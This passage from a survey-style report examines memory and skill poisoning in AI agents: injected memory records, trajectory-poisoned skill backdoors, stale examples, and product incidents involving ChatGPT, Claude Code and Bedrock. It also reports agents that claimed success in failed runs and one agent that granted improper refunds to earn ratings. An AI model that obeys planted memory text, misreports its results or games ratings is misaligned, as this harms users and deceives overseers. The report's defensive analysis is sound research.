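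For this reason, having millions of records probably would not be enough to make a hospital system safe, although Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect it would. A newly registered patient may have no clean records to compete with the planted ones. The dilution effect itself is still credible, and *SMSR* (2026) derives a formal bound for it.

A more technical attack also worked on a memory that already held other conversations. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded an agent's memory with conversations from 19 subject areas, then allowed the attacker a single message. The message combined a passage full of terms typical of one subject, so that the retriever would select it, with a short string that a program had optimised to force a fixed answer. In a memory system called MemoryOS, the retriever returned the message for 46.5% of later questions on the subject, and the model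 gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, or 35.6% overall. In another system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. Retrieval became less frequent as more questions followed. For finance, the retrieval rate was 52.4% on the first question and 30.2% over the first 50.

These results are better evidence about retrieval than about in-context learning, because the string is a command and gives the model no example to imitate. The attacker also needs access to the language model's internals to optimise the string. A string made for one 7-billion-weight model didn't work at all on the 3- and 14-billion-weight versions, although optimising it on two sizes together raised success after retrieval to 36.8% and 64.2%. The models were small and open. Three simpler kinds of attack succeeded 0% of the time.

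### Persistence and spread over many sessions

The largest test, MemoryDojo, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, tracks planted text through long sequences of work. It contains 155 simulated histories, or trajectories, each a series of tasks in separate sessions that share one memory. In 93 trajectories, the agent works in a single domain, which may be office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. Another 31 mix all four domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 begin with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. The attacker adds one piece of text to one tool result, such as an email that the agent opens, and does nothing more.

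The planted text is an instruction, such as to forward invoices to a certain address, and the agent may save it as a user's preference, a fact or part of a summary. Because the text is not always a demonstration, the results apply to agent memory in general and only partly to stored examples.

The researchers tested five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the prompt, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links facts to full episodes. They also compared plain text with a version that another language model had optimised using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice tasks. The table shows percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna in single-domain trajectories.

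| Memory system | Planted text | Immediate success | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Plain | 25 | 99 | 90 | 23 | 21 | 46 |
| A-MEM | Optimised | 19 | 98 | 93 | 47 | 44 | 71 |
| Graphiti | Plain | 23 | 98 | 33 | 23 | 8 | 25 |
| Graphiti | Optimised | 4 | 100 | 31 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Letta | Plain | 24 | 99 | 65 | 24 | 15 | 17 |
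| Letta | Optimised | 26 | 96 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | Plain | 21 | 61 | 57 | 14 | 8 | 15 |
| Mem0 | Optimised | 10 | 77 | 72 | 29 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | Plain | 23 | 98 | 86 | 24 | 20 | 39 |
| Memora | Optimised | 25 | 99 | 93 | 32 | 30 | 67 |

Four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, so the outcome depended mostly on what happened after storage. Graphiti, for instance, kept full episodes but returned only facts drawn from them. In one banking run, the stored episode contained the planted text word for word, but the returned facts did not include it. Optimisation did little to improve retrieval in most systems. It mainly made the agent more likely to obey, raising that rate in Letta from 24% to 64%.

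A test that ended with the first session would have missed delayed effects and made both Graphiti and Mem0 look fairly safe. With optimised text, Graphiti's agent carried out the instruction immediately in 4% of runs and at least once later in 30%. For Mem0, the figures were 10% and 40%.

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the retriever returns the original planted record, from propagation, where it returns a newer record that also carries the instruction. The next table breaks down, in percentages, the later tasks in which poisoned text reached the prompt.

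| Memory system | Plain: original only | Plain: newer only | Plain: both | Optimised: original only | Optimised: newer only | Optimised: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60 | 8 | 32 | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Graphiti | 82 | 5 | 13 | 63 | 18 | 20 |
| Letta | 77 | 2 | 21 | 46 | 1 | 53 |
| Mem0 | 78 | 1 | 21 | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| Memora | 62 | 7 | 31 | 48 | 12 | 40 |

With optimised text, newer records were involved in 37% to 63% of these cases, so deleting the original record would often leave the attack partly in place. MemoryDojo doesn't save retrieved text again, so a newer record can only get the instruction from what the agent wrote or did in a later session. Some of these records probably show the agent following the instruction. If so, an attack that began as an instruction can become a demonstration, through the same process that spreads an agent's ordinary mistakes.

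Earlier conversation weakened the attack considerably. These are the percentages for the trajectories that began with harmless history:

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 38 | 4.7 | 31 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Letta | 96 | 8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 48 | 19 | 2.6 | 22 |
| Memora | 97 | 44 | 5.3 | 45 |

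In mixed-domain trajectories without the history, Letta retrieved the text in 56% of later tasks, and its attack rate stayed near 15% even more than 30 sessions after the text was planted. With the history, Letta's attack rate was zero, and A-MEM and Memora each retrieved the text over 30 points less often. These results are much stronger evidence for the dilution effect than a single pair of patients. However, 45% of Memora's runs included at least one harmful action. A 5% risk per task is low for a single request, but it adds up when an agent works through dozens of them.

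The pattern across systems was similar for three other models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, even though the researchers had optimised the text for Luna. A-MEM and Memora were still among the most affected systems, and Graphiti was still the least affected. A developer's choice of memory system may therefore matter as much as the choice of model, although the systems also had different rules for how much text to retrieve.

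Processing memories more selectively also seems to help in teams of agents. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested a malicious agent that poisons its team's shared memory. A system that filtered and organised past collaborations before reuse cut retrieval of the poison from 86.6–100% to 51.3–58.3%, but the attack still worked. Attackers can also design records to survive such selection, with reported success rates of up to 95% in *MemPoison* (2026).

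### Poisoned records that become skills

Some agents also turn their records into skills, which are written procedures that the agent loads as guidance for similar tasks. A language model, called the evolver, reads a batch of task records, looks for recurring lessons, and writes or revises the skill. An attacker who contributes a few of those records may get the evolver to write a bad habit into the skill, where the agent would treat it as an instruction rather than an example.

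*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on two systems, SkillClaw and Trace2Skill. SkillClaw pools sessions from many users, and Trace2Skill analyses each record separately before merging the lessons. The researchers poisoned three of the 30 records in each batch. The poisoned records described realistic spreadsheet tasks in which the harmful step seemed to cause success, or its absence to cause failure. The table shows how often the step ended up in the skill.

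| Harmful step | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Deleting source files | 92.7% | 82.7% |
| Installing software from an untrusted source | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Disabling safety checks | 97.3% | 18.7% |
| All | 91.0% (546 of 600) | 61.5% (369 of 600) |

Disabling safety checks was the easiest step to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. The researchers explain that Trace2Skill learned from failed tasks in this experiment, and a spreadsheet task is unlikely to fail because a safety waiver is missing. How often the step was adopted also varied with the evolver's model. In SkillClaw, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models did so in all 100.

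The step entered the skill more often when more records were poisoned. With one poisoned record in 30, it did so in 5 of 25 trials, with two in 21, and with three in all 25. Adding clean records gave much less protection than in the retrieval tests, and three poisoned records in a batch of 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. This is probably because an evolver reads the whole batch for recurring patterns, so the poisoned records don't have to outrank the clean ones. The way the records presented the step also made a large difference. It entered the skill in all 25 trials when the records tied it to the outcome, but in only 8 when it appeared at a single point with no such link.

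Chen, Jiang and colleagues switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks and used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. They examined only the text of the skill, so their rates measure how often a bad rule gets written down, and an agent might still refuse to follow it.

Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, did measure later behaviour. Their attacker can only submit tasks, and words them so that the agent performs an extra action whenever a certain cue is present and states this rule in its reasoning. The evolver then generalises the rule into the skill. Luo, Wang and Shu then gave the agent new tasks that contained the cue but not the attacker's wording. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the task correctly and performed the extra action. The rates below are averages over three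 kinds of task, and SkillOpt is the second skill-building system.

| Model | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Half of the 40 records in each batch were poisoned. That is a large share, but in a separate test on SkillOpt, five poisoned records were enough for a 39.4% success rate. Poisoning all 40 worked less well than poisoning 20, probably because the evolver needed clean cases to learn when not to act. The rule also survived up to five further updates from clean records, with the attack's success rate staying between 42.2% and 46.7%.

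The extra action was innocuous, such as adding a code to an answer or a spreadsheet cell. A model might be more reluctant to learn a plainly harmful action, so the 70% figure is better read as evidence that rules can pass from requests into skills than as a forecast of how often the attack would work for fraud. The result is still worrying because deleting the poisoned task records after an attack doesn't remove a rule that is already in the skill.

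Checking that a task succeeded before learning from it may not help either, because the agent in Luo and colleagues' experiments usually also did the requested work correctly. *SkillPoison* (2026) exploits the same weakness by poisoning skills through verified successful experiences, on the grounds that openly malicious experiences seldom accumulate into a lasting skill.

### Success rates and the number of attacks

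Every rate in these tests applies only when someone attempts an attack. The number of incidents in practice also depends on how many people try, how many agents they can reach, and how often a later request retrieves the planted record. In a simulation, the researcher makes the attempt and submits the victim's request, so both always happen. A 5% success rate would mean about 50 successful attacks a month if attackers made 1,000 attempts a month, but even a 90% rate would mean less than one a year if they made only one attempt a year.

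Some of the assumptions behind these attacks may be rare in products. MINJA needs either a memory that several users share or a stolen account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack, Zombie Agents, because in one type of memory it works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent. The simulations also treat attacks alike regardless of motive, although a seller has an obvious reason to redirect shoppers to a different product and few people would gain from swapping two patients' records.

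Many of these attacks are hard to notice, so a count of known incidents would not settle the question. A bad answer may reach a different user weeks after the attacker has left.

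## Long simulations with wrong or outdated examples

An agent's memory can fill with bad examples even without an attacker, either because the agent copies its own mistakes or because correct records go out of date. Researchers study these problems by running agents through long series of tasks and tracking whether they improve or get worse.

### Three agents and four rules for saving records

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in three agents. The health-record agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about a hospital database, using four retrieved examples per question. The driving agent planned a car's path in 2,000 situations, using one example per situation. It succeeded if its path was on average within 2.5 metres of the true one. The intrusion agent classified 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack, using three examples per sample.

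Each agent started with 100 to 180 records and followed one of four rules for saving new records. The first rule was to save nothing, and the second was to save everything. The third used a coarse write gate, where a language model judged each result. For the health-record agent, this judgment was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. The fourth used a strict gate, which compared each result with the known correct answer as a stand-in for human review. The table shows success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

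| Rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Save everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse write gate | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict write gate | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

The health-record and driving agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. On health records, the coarse gate more than doubled accuracy compared with saving everything, although it made the store only about a fifth smaller. Many of the worst records were probably unfinished attempts, which are easy to catch. The coarse gate was less useful for driving, where the agent did worse with it than with a fixed store. The choice of rule made little difference to the intrusion agent, with a gap of only 40 tasks out of 1,200 between the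 best and worst rules.

The strict gate's results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because few products have a correct answer on file for every task and real reviewers make mistakes.

### How errors spread from one record to the next

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a retrieved record's input closely resembles the current task, the agent's output tends to resemble the record's output. Close matches become more common as the store grows, so the quality of the records matters more over time. The driving agent showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

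This correlation doesn't prove that the agents copy, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the path in each one with the true path. The agent immediately did better, so the stored responses must have been affecting its plans.

The experiment also showed error propagation. Suppose the refund assistant once fails to ask for an order number and saves the case. A similar request retrieves that case, the assistant skips the check again, and the store then holds two bad examples. The next request may retrieve both. The driving agent at first did worse with its own records than with the true paths, and this gap widened over time when it saved everything or used the coarse gate. With the strict gate, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better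 with its own records. More recent agents may have a related problem. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluates agents on long AI research tasks, describes cases in which memory preserved an early misjudgement and kept the agent on a route it should have reconsidered.

Bad examples can hurt an agent's performance even if they don't spread. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial store, performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, although the agent saved nothing new. Developers therefore need to check the initial records as well as the ones an agent adds.

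A correct record can also be a poor example. Two customers might describe broken blenders in almost the same words, one 59 days after purchase and the other 61, but only the first is due a refund. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for retrieving records whose inputs resemble the current task but whose outputs are a poor guide to it. A write gate would not stop such a record, because the original response was correct.

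### Deleting unused and unhelpful records

The researchers then tested two rules for deleting records. The first removes those that the agent rarely uses. If r(t) is the number of times the retriever has returned a record by task t, and t′ is an earlier task, the rule deletes the record when

r(t) − r(t′) ≤ α.

For the health-record agent, the interval was 200 tasks and α was 0, so the rule deleted any record that had gone unused for 200 tasks.

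The second rule removes records that haven't helped. Let uᵢ be the evaluator's score for the i-th task on which the agent used the record, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. After n uses, the rule deletes the record when

n ≥ 5 and (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n ≤ β.

With the strict evaluator, the deletion threshold β was 0.7 for health records. A record that the agent had used on ten tasks, six of them successful, would score 0.6 and be deleted.

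Xiong and colleagues also combined the two rules. Their formula would delete a record only if it failed both tests, but the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so their software probably deleted records that failed either test. The same evaluator, strict or coarse, controlled both saving and usefulness-based deletion. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Evaluator | Records deleted | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
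|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict | Unused | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict | Unhelpful | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Strict | Both | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Coarse | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Coarse | Unused | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Coarse | Unhelpful | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Coarse | Both | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

Deleting unused records saved a lot of space with little loss of performance. With the strict evaluator, it reduced the health-record store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Deleting unhelpful records improved all three agents when the evaluator was strict, but when it was coarse, the driving agent lost 3 points and the intrusion agent lost almost 8. A poor evaluator does harm both by letting in bad records and by deleting good ones later.

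Misaligned experience replay may explain why the strict version worked. The records it deleted and the records it kept had inputs about equally similar to the current task, but the agent's outputs were much less similar to those in the deleted records.

### New kinds of task and new correct answers

The conditions around an example store can change in two ways. The first is a change in P(q), the distribution of requests. As winter approaches, the refund shop may get more questions about heaters and fewer about fans, while the right response to each question stays the same. The second is a change in P(a | q), the correct answer to a given request. For example, the shop may cut its refund period, so that the same question needs a different response.

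Xiong and colleagues tested only the first kind of shift. They sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three clusters of similar tasks and ran the clusters one after another. Success rates varied between clusters but generally stayed close to those of a run without the shift. The driving agent with a strict gate and no deletion did better than in the run without the shift. On health records, deleting only unhelpful records worked less well than the combined rule. These results are encouraging for a product whose customers change, but they don't show what happens when the product's rules change.

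The deletion rules might respond slowly to a policy change. Suppose the agent has used a record on 40 tasks and succeeded on 36 of them when the shop changes its policy, and every later use fails. With β = 0.7, the record is deleted only after the twelfth failure, when its average drops to 36/52, or 0.69. A record with a longer good history would last longer. Averaging over recent uses would be faster, but either version needs an evaluator that already applies the new policy. *PACMI* (2026) points out that stale records can stay in regular use, so deleting unused records would not help.

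### Outdated facts

Several experiments from 2026 did change the correct answers. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), two models answered 74 questions, each with four numbered statements and instructions that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models got every question right when given the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. All 50 errors across the two models repeated the outdated fact.

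The test may exaggerate the effect of age. Many of the outdated facts were true and the updates were invented, such as one that attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may have answered from their training rather than from the update. Even so, the result shows that adding a correction to a store isn't enough if the old version stays there.

Overwriting the old version seems to work better. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents customer-support, IT and personal-assistant tasks that depended on a fact the user had since revised. In their main test with GPT-4.1-mini, agents succeeded on 75–100% of these tasks, depending on the domain, when their memory store overwrote old values. They succeeded on 35–70% with embedding retrieval, which could return old and new values together. Even when retrieval returned the latest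 value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. Combining the two methods worked less well than overwriting alone, because retrieval brought the old values back.

Each of these rates comes from only ten short series of tasks, so they are rough. Stored demonstrations are also harder to update than an address, which has one field to overwrite. A change in the refund period affects every stored case that mentions the period or relies on it without stating it.

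### Changed software and changed rules

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on outdated examples. The researchers built a simple calendar, task list and mail program, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, one version of the calendar stored an event's invitees under "attendees" and the other under "guests". An agent completed one task, the software changed without notice, and the agent then received a similar task in the same conversation. If the agent used the old form, the software accepted the request but ignored the part it didn't recognise.

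The tests used six models, none of them a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Agents could find complete documentation with one search. Those with no earlier task succeeded 88–100% of the time, and those with an earlier task on the current version always succeeded. Agents with an outdated earlier task succeeded only 26–49% of the time. The 49% came from tests in which the tool description, which the agent could see without searching, listed the new field or value. The agents reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

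Incomplete documentation made valid experience more useful and outdated experience more harmful. When the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Xu and colleagues found that experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. They saw the same failure when the experience was in memory files, retrieved notes or skills, and the failure got worse as the number of earlier tasks increased.

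Many of these errors would have been exposed if the software had rejected outdated requests instead of silently accepting them. This design is plausible, though, since real services sometimes ignore fields they don't recognise. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that developers rarely track which version of a tool a stored record applies to.

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that memory helped agents a lot despite unannounced changes. They ran 20 models through 352 tasks in 18 simulated settings, including cinema bookings and emergency response, and made 26 changes to rules, permissions, resources and tools during the runs. The agents saved notes and skills instead of full demonstrations. The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the strongest models. The last column shows the percentage of necessary corrections that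 the agent had saved after its first task under the new conditions.

| Model | Average without memory | Average with memory | First task after a change, with memory | Corrections saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |

The two studies seem to disagree about whether outdated memory is worse than none, but their tests differ in how much of the memory was wrong and how easily the agent could find the right answer. In the calendar test, the agent's only memory was wrong, and the right answer was easy to look up. Huang and colleagues limited how much an agent could explore, which put agents without memory at a serious disadvantage, and each change left much of the saved information valid. An agent is probably better off without its old examples when they cover exactly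 what has changed and it can easily check the current rules.

Recovery was also incomplete. Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which the agent had recorded the relevant information correctly before the change. The agent had saved 21.5% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 64.6% after the fourth. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the first evidence of the change sometimes appeared in later tasks. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), all six models finished 6.9 to 19.2 points below the level they had reached before a rule change.

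It may be better to mark an outdated record as inactive than to delete it, because an agent cannot reuse a deleted record if the old conditions return. In *LongBusBench* (2026), a simulation of bus control, an agent with a memory system called MEMBus abandoned an outdated stored program after 2.47 hours, while a comparison agent took 3.75 hours. When the original conditions came back, the MEMBus agent returned to the program in 98% of cases and the comparison agent in 12%.

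### From lower accuracy to unsafe behaviour

Accuracy is a poor measure of harm because it counts all errors equally. The intrusion agent's score drops by the same amount whether it confuses two kinds of flooding attack or labels an attack harmless. A planned path three metres from the true one can be safe, while a much closer one can still hit a pedestrian. A health-record agent could give a correct answer that also reveals another patient's details. To learn whether accumulated records make an agent less safe, researchers have to measure unsafe behaviour directly.

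*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and saved lessons about useful strategies. With these lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before the repairs, and produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The repair tasks were not meant to teach the agent to comply with harmful requests. However, the researchers compared the full set of lessons with no memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having a longer prompt about getting code to work.

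They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60, then dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, which lost the shop money but earned a genuine high rating from the customer. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is only one simulation with ten test requests, but it shows why a gate that saves highly rated records may be unsafe.

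*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models, using 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a record of past actions with feedback, followed by a new request. In customer service, ten of the 11 models acted unsafely in 90–100% of cases with these records, compared with 0–10% without them. In finance, the rates with records ranged from 0% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices in any of the four areas. The exact rates are uncertain because each area had only ten cases, and the researchers designed the cases to expose this problem. Still, Claude's result suggests that training can greatly affect how a model handles misleading records.

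Another difficulty with long simulations is that an agent with memory can make errors that its memory didn't cause, as *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out. To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, paused at intervals to give office assistants the same 40 requests with and without memory. They counted a violation only if the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record. The simulated assistants worked for a medical practice and a university, and nobody attacked them.

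Violations generally increased as memory grew. In the two simulated offices, violation rates reached about 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that favoured recent records. Many violations revealed one person's information to another. Others relied on stale facts. For example, an assistant working with real company emails used an old postcode even though the current email corrected it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these percentages greatly overstate the risk of an ordinary request. A random sample of requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

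In a second experiment, the researchers tested agents with access to a user's files and passwords. Each agent had saved a note describing a routine task, and following the note would expose a password. They kept the note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary developer conversation to the agent's memory. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and software. With GPT-5.4, it reached two of the 20 test tasks (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on the other.

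This seems to contradict the attack tests, in which harmless history made planted text less effective. The results probably differ because these agents read their memory files directly, without a retriever. The extra text could not push the unsafe note out of the prompt, but it could draw attention away from the agent's safety instructions.

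## Reports from products in use

Reports on real products are the best evidence of whether anyone attempts these attacks outside simulations. Companies have tried to plant favourable instructions in the memories of AI assistants, and security researchers have poisoned the memories of several well-known products. No known public report shows an attacker using a poisoned demonstration to change a deployed model's answers to other users.

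Yang and colleagues cite three reports to support their argument that memory can turn a single exposure into a lasting behaviour: Microsoft's survey of email traffic, a demonstration by the security group Unit 42 on its own chatbot, and the security firm Socket's account of a malware campaign. None of the reports identifies a person harmed by a poisoned memory.

### Businesses that ask assistants to remember them

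The clearest evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

Most people would encounter such a prompt by clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which requests a summary of the page and then tells the assistant to remember the site as, for example, "a trusted source for citations". If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation. The most aggressive prompts tried to make the assistant store whole passages of marketing copy.

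Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one of the businesses sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools for adding these buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to appear in more AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anyone received a biased answer. Its researchers showed, with a fictional website, that one click could add the site to an assistant's memory as a trusted source. They noted that the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The harms in the report, such as a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

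Microsoft says it has added several protections to its assistant, Copilot, including filters for known attacks, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

### Malicious packages and coding assistants

Socket reported on TrapDoor, a malware campaign against cryptocurrency and AI developers. According to the OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, the attackers distributed more than 34 malicious packages through three libraries of code that developers routinely install. They hijacked coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor by prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). Their targets were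 passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

The OECD classifies TrapDoor as an incident with direct harm, but its summary doesn't mention any victims or losses. It also doesn't mention anything the malware left in an assistant's memory. The campaign is therefore good evidence that criminals target coding assistants, but weaker evidence that they poison those assistants' memory.

Cisco researchers showed how a malicious package could do that. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which kept notes on each project in text files. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where they had the same standing as the developer's instructions. The researchers had the agent set up a project, and with the user's approval it installed a package whose installation script overwrote the notes. The script also changed the computer's settings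 so that the agent's memory would turn back on if the user had switched it off.

The new notes described insecure practices as project requirements. When the researchers asked where to keep an API key, a password that lets one program use another, the agent recommended a source file that would be saved with the rest of the code. It advised against the usual safer options and gave no warning.

After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so they no longer had the same authority. A script could still edit them. Anthropic treats anything running under the user's account as trusted and holds users responsible for checking the software they install.

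This position has some merit, because a script that can rewrite an agent's notes can usually steal files directly, which was also a weakness of the MemoryGraft experiment. But poisoned notes can do a different kind of damage. The agent may keep giving bad advice after the user has deleted the package, and colleagues may copy the resulting code. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, in which a Cisco researcher called Anthropic's change the right fix for this route and asked how many other tools still trust their saved text by default.

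### Chatbots that saved an attacker's text

The last of the three reports is *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), from Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Researchers Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel chatbot with the Amazon Bedrock Agents service. At the end of each session, a language model summarised the conversation, and the service added the summary to the chatbot's instructions in later sessions.

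A test user asked the chatbot to read a web page about national parks. The page contained hidden text that targeted the summariser. The chatbot's reply therefore looked normal, but the summary recorded the attacker's instruction as one of the session's goals. When the user later booked a trip, the chatbot made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server. This is the summary route that Dash and colleagues describe. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who opened the page.

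No customer was involved, and the researchers had left off Bedrock's optional filter against prompt attacks. Amazon told them that turning it on gives effective protection. Unit 42 accepted that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack and did not consider the attack a flaw in the platform. The report includes no test with the protections on and no count of failed attempts with them off. It shows that the standard summariser can save an attacker's instruction, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in a well-configured product.

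Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT. After a user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT saved the attacker's rules to its memory and followed them before answering each later message, even in new chats. OpenAI had already tried to keep memory separate from connected services such as Gmail by blocking the use of memory in a chat that had already used a connected service. Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and a connected service afterwards.

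Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice. Here the planted text was a false fact instead of a rule. A filter that looks for commands could easily miss it, because a false allergy or diagnosis reads like any other entry.

Radware reported the problems on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, almost 12 weeks later. Radware described no real victims. It recorded a 100% success rate for one version of the attack but did not give the number of attempts.

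### The closest case to a poisoned demonstration

In all these cases, the planted text was a fact, a preference or an instruction, not a demonstration. The closest public case to a poisoned demonstration involves Vanna, an open-source tool that turns plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries.

Vanna's developers call the contents of its store "training data", although using them doesn't change the model's weights. In *Training Advice*, they say the most important items are pairs of questions and queries known to be correct. According to *Generating SQL for Other Database using OpenAI via Vanna.AI*, the tool finds the ten most relevant items for each new question and adds them to the prompt, so its store is an example store with k = 10.

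The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) describes a flaw in Vanna 0.3.4 that lets an attacker add malicious SQL to this store over the network without logging in. The attacker can then get the tool to generate a matching query that writes any file to the victim's computer, which may give the attacker control of it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Two reports suggest that attackers have tried to exploit the flaw. The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy systems to detect attacks, recorded 39 connections related to it on 6 September 2026. A decoy has no real users or useful examples, so an attack on one shows only that somebody is looking for vulnerable systems. A separate threat-intelligence feed lists a successful exploitation. The database gives each entry a confidence of 70%, and neither includes details of a victim.

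Even a successful attack of this kind would differ from the ones in the simulations. The attacker supplies both the stored SQL and the request that triggers it, so nobody else has to ask a question, and the damage occurs because the software runs the resulting query with too much access. An attacker who can add to the store could also plant a subtly wrong query that the tool would copy when an employee asked for last month's sales. The public records do not show that anyone has done this.

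Vanna also shows how hard it can be to maintain a store after a flaw becomes public. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) lists no fixed version. Vanna's documentation tells developers to remove obsolete or incorrect items, but GCVE (2026) reports another flaw in one version of the function that removes them. The person who found it contacted the vendor and got no reply.

Larger products also store experience from past tasks. Amazon's AgentCore, a newer service for running agents, does this with episodic memory, which is described in *Build agents to learn from experiences using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore episodic memory*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a problem with the access permissions that AgentCore's starter kit creates automatically. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* (2026), these permissions let any agent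 read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same Amazon account.

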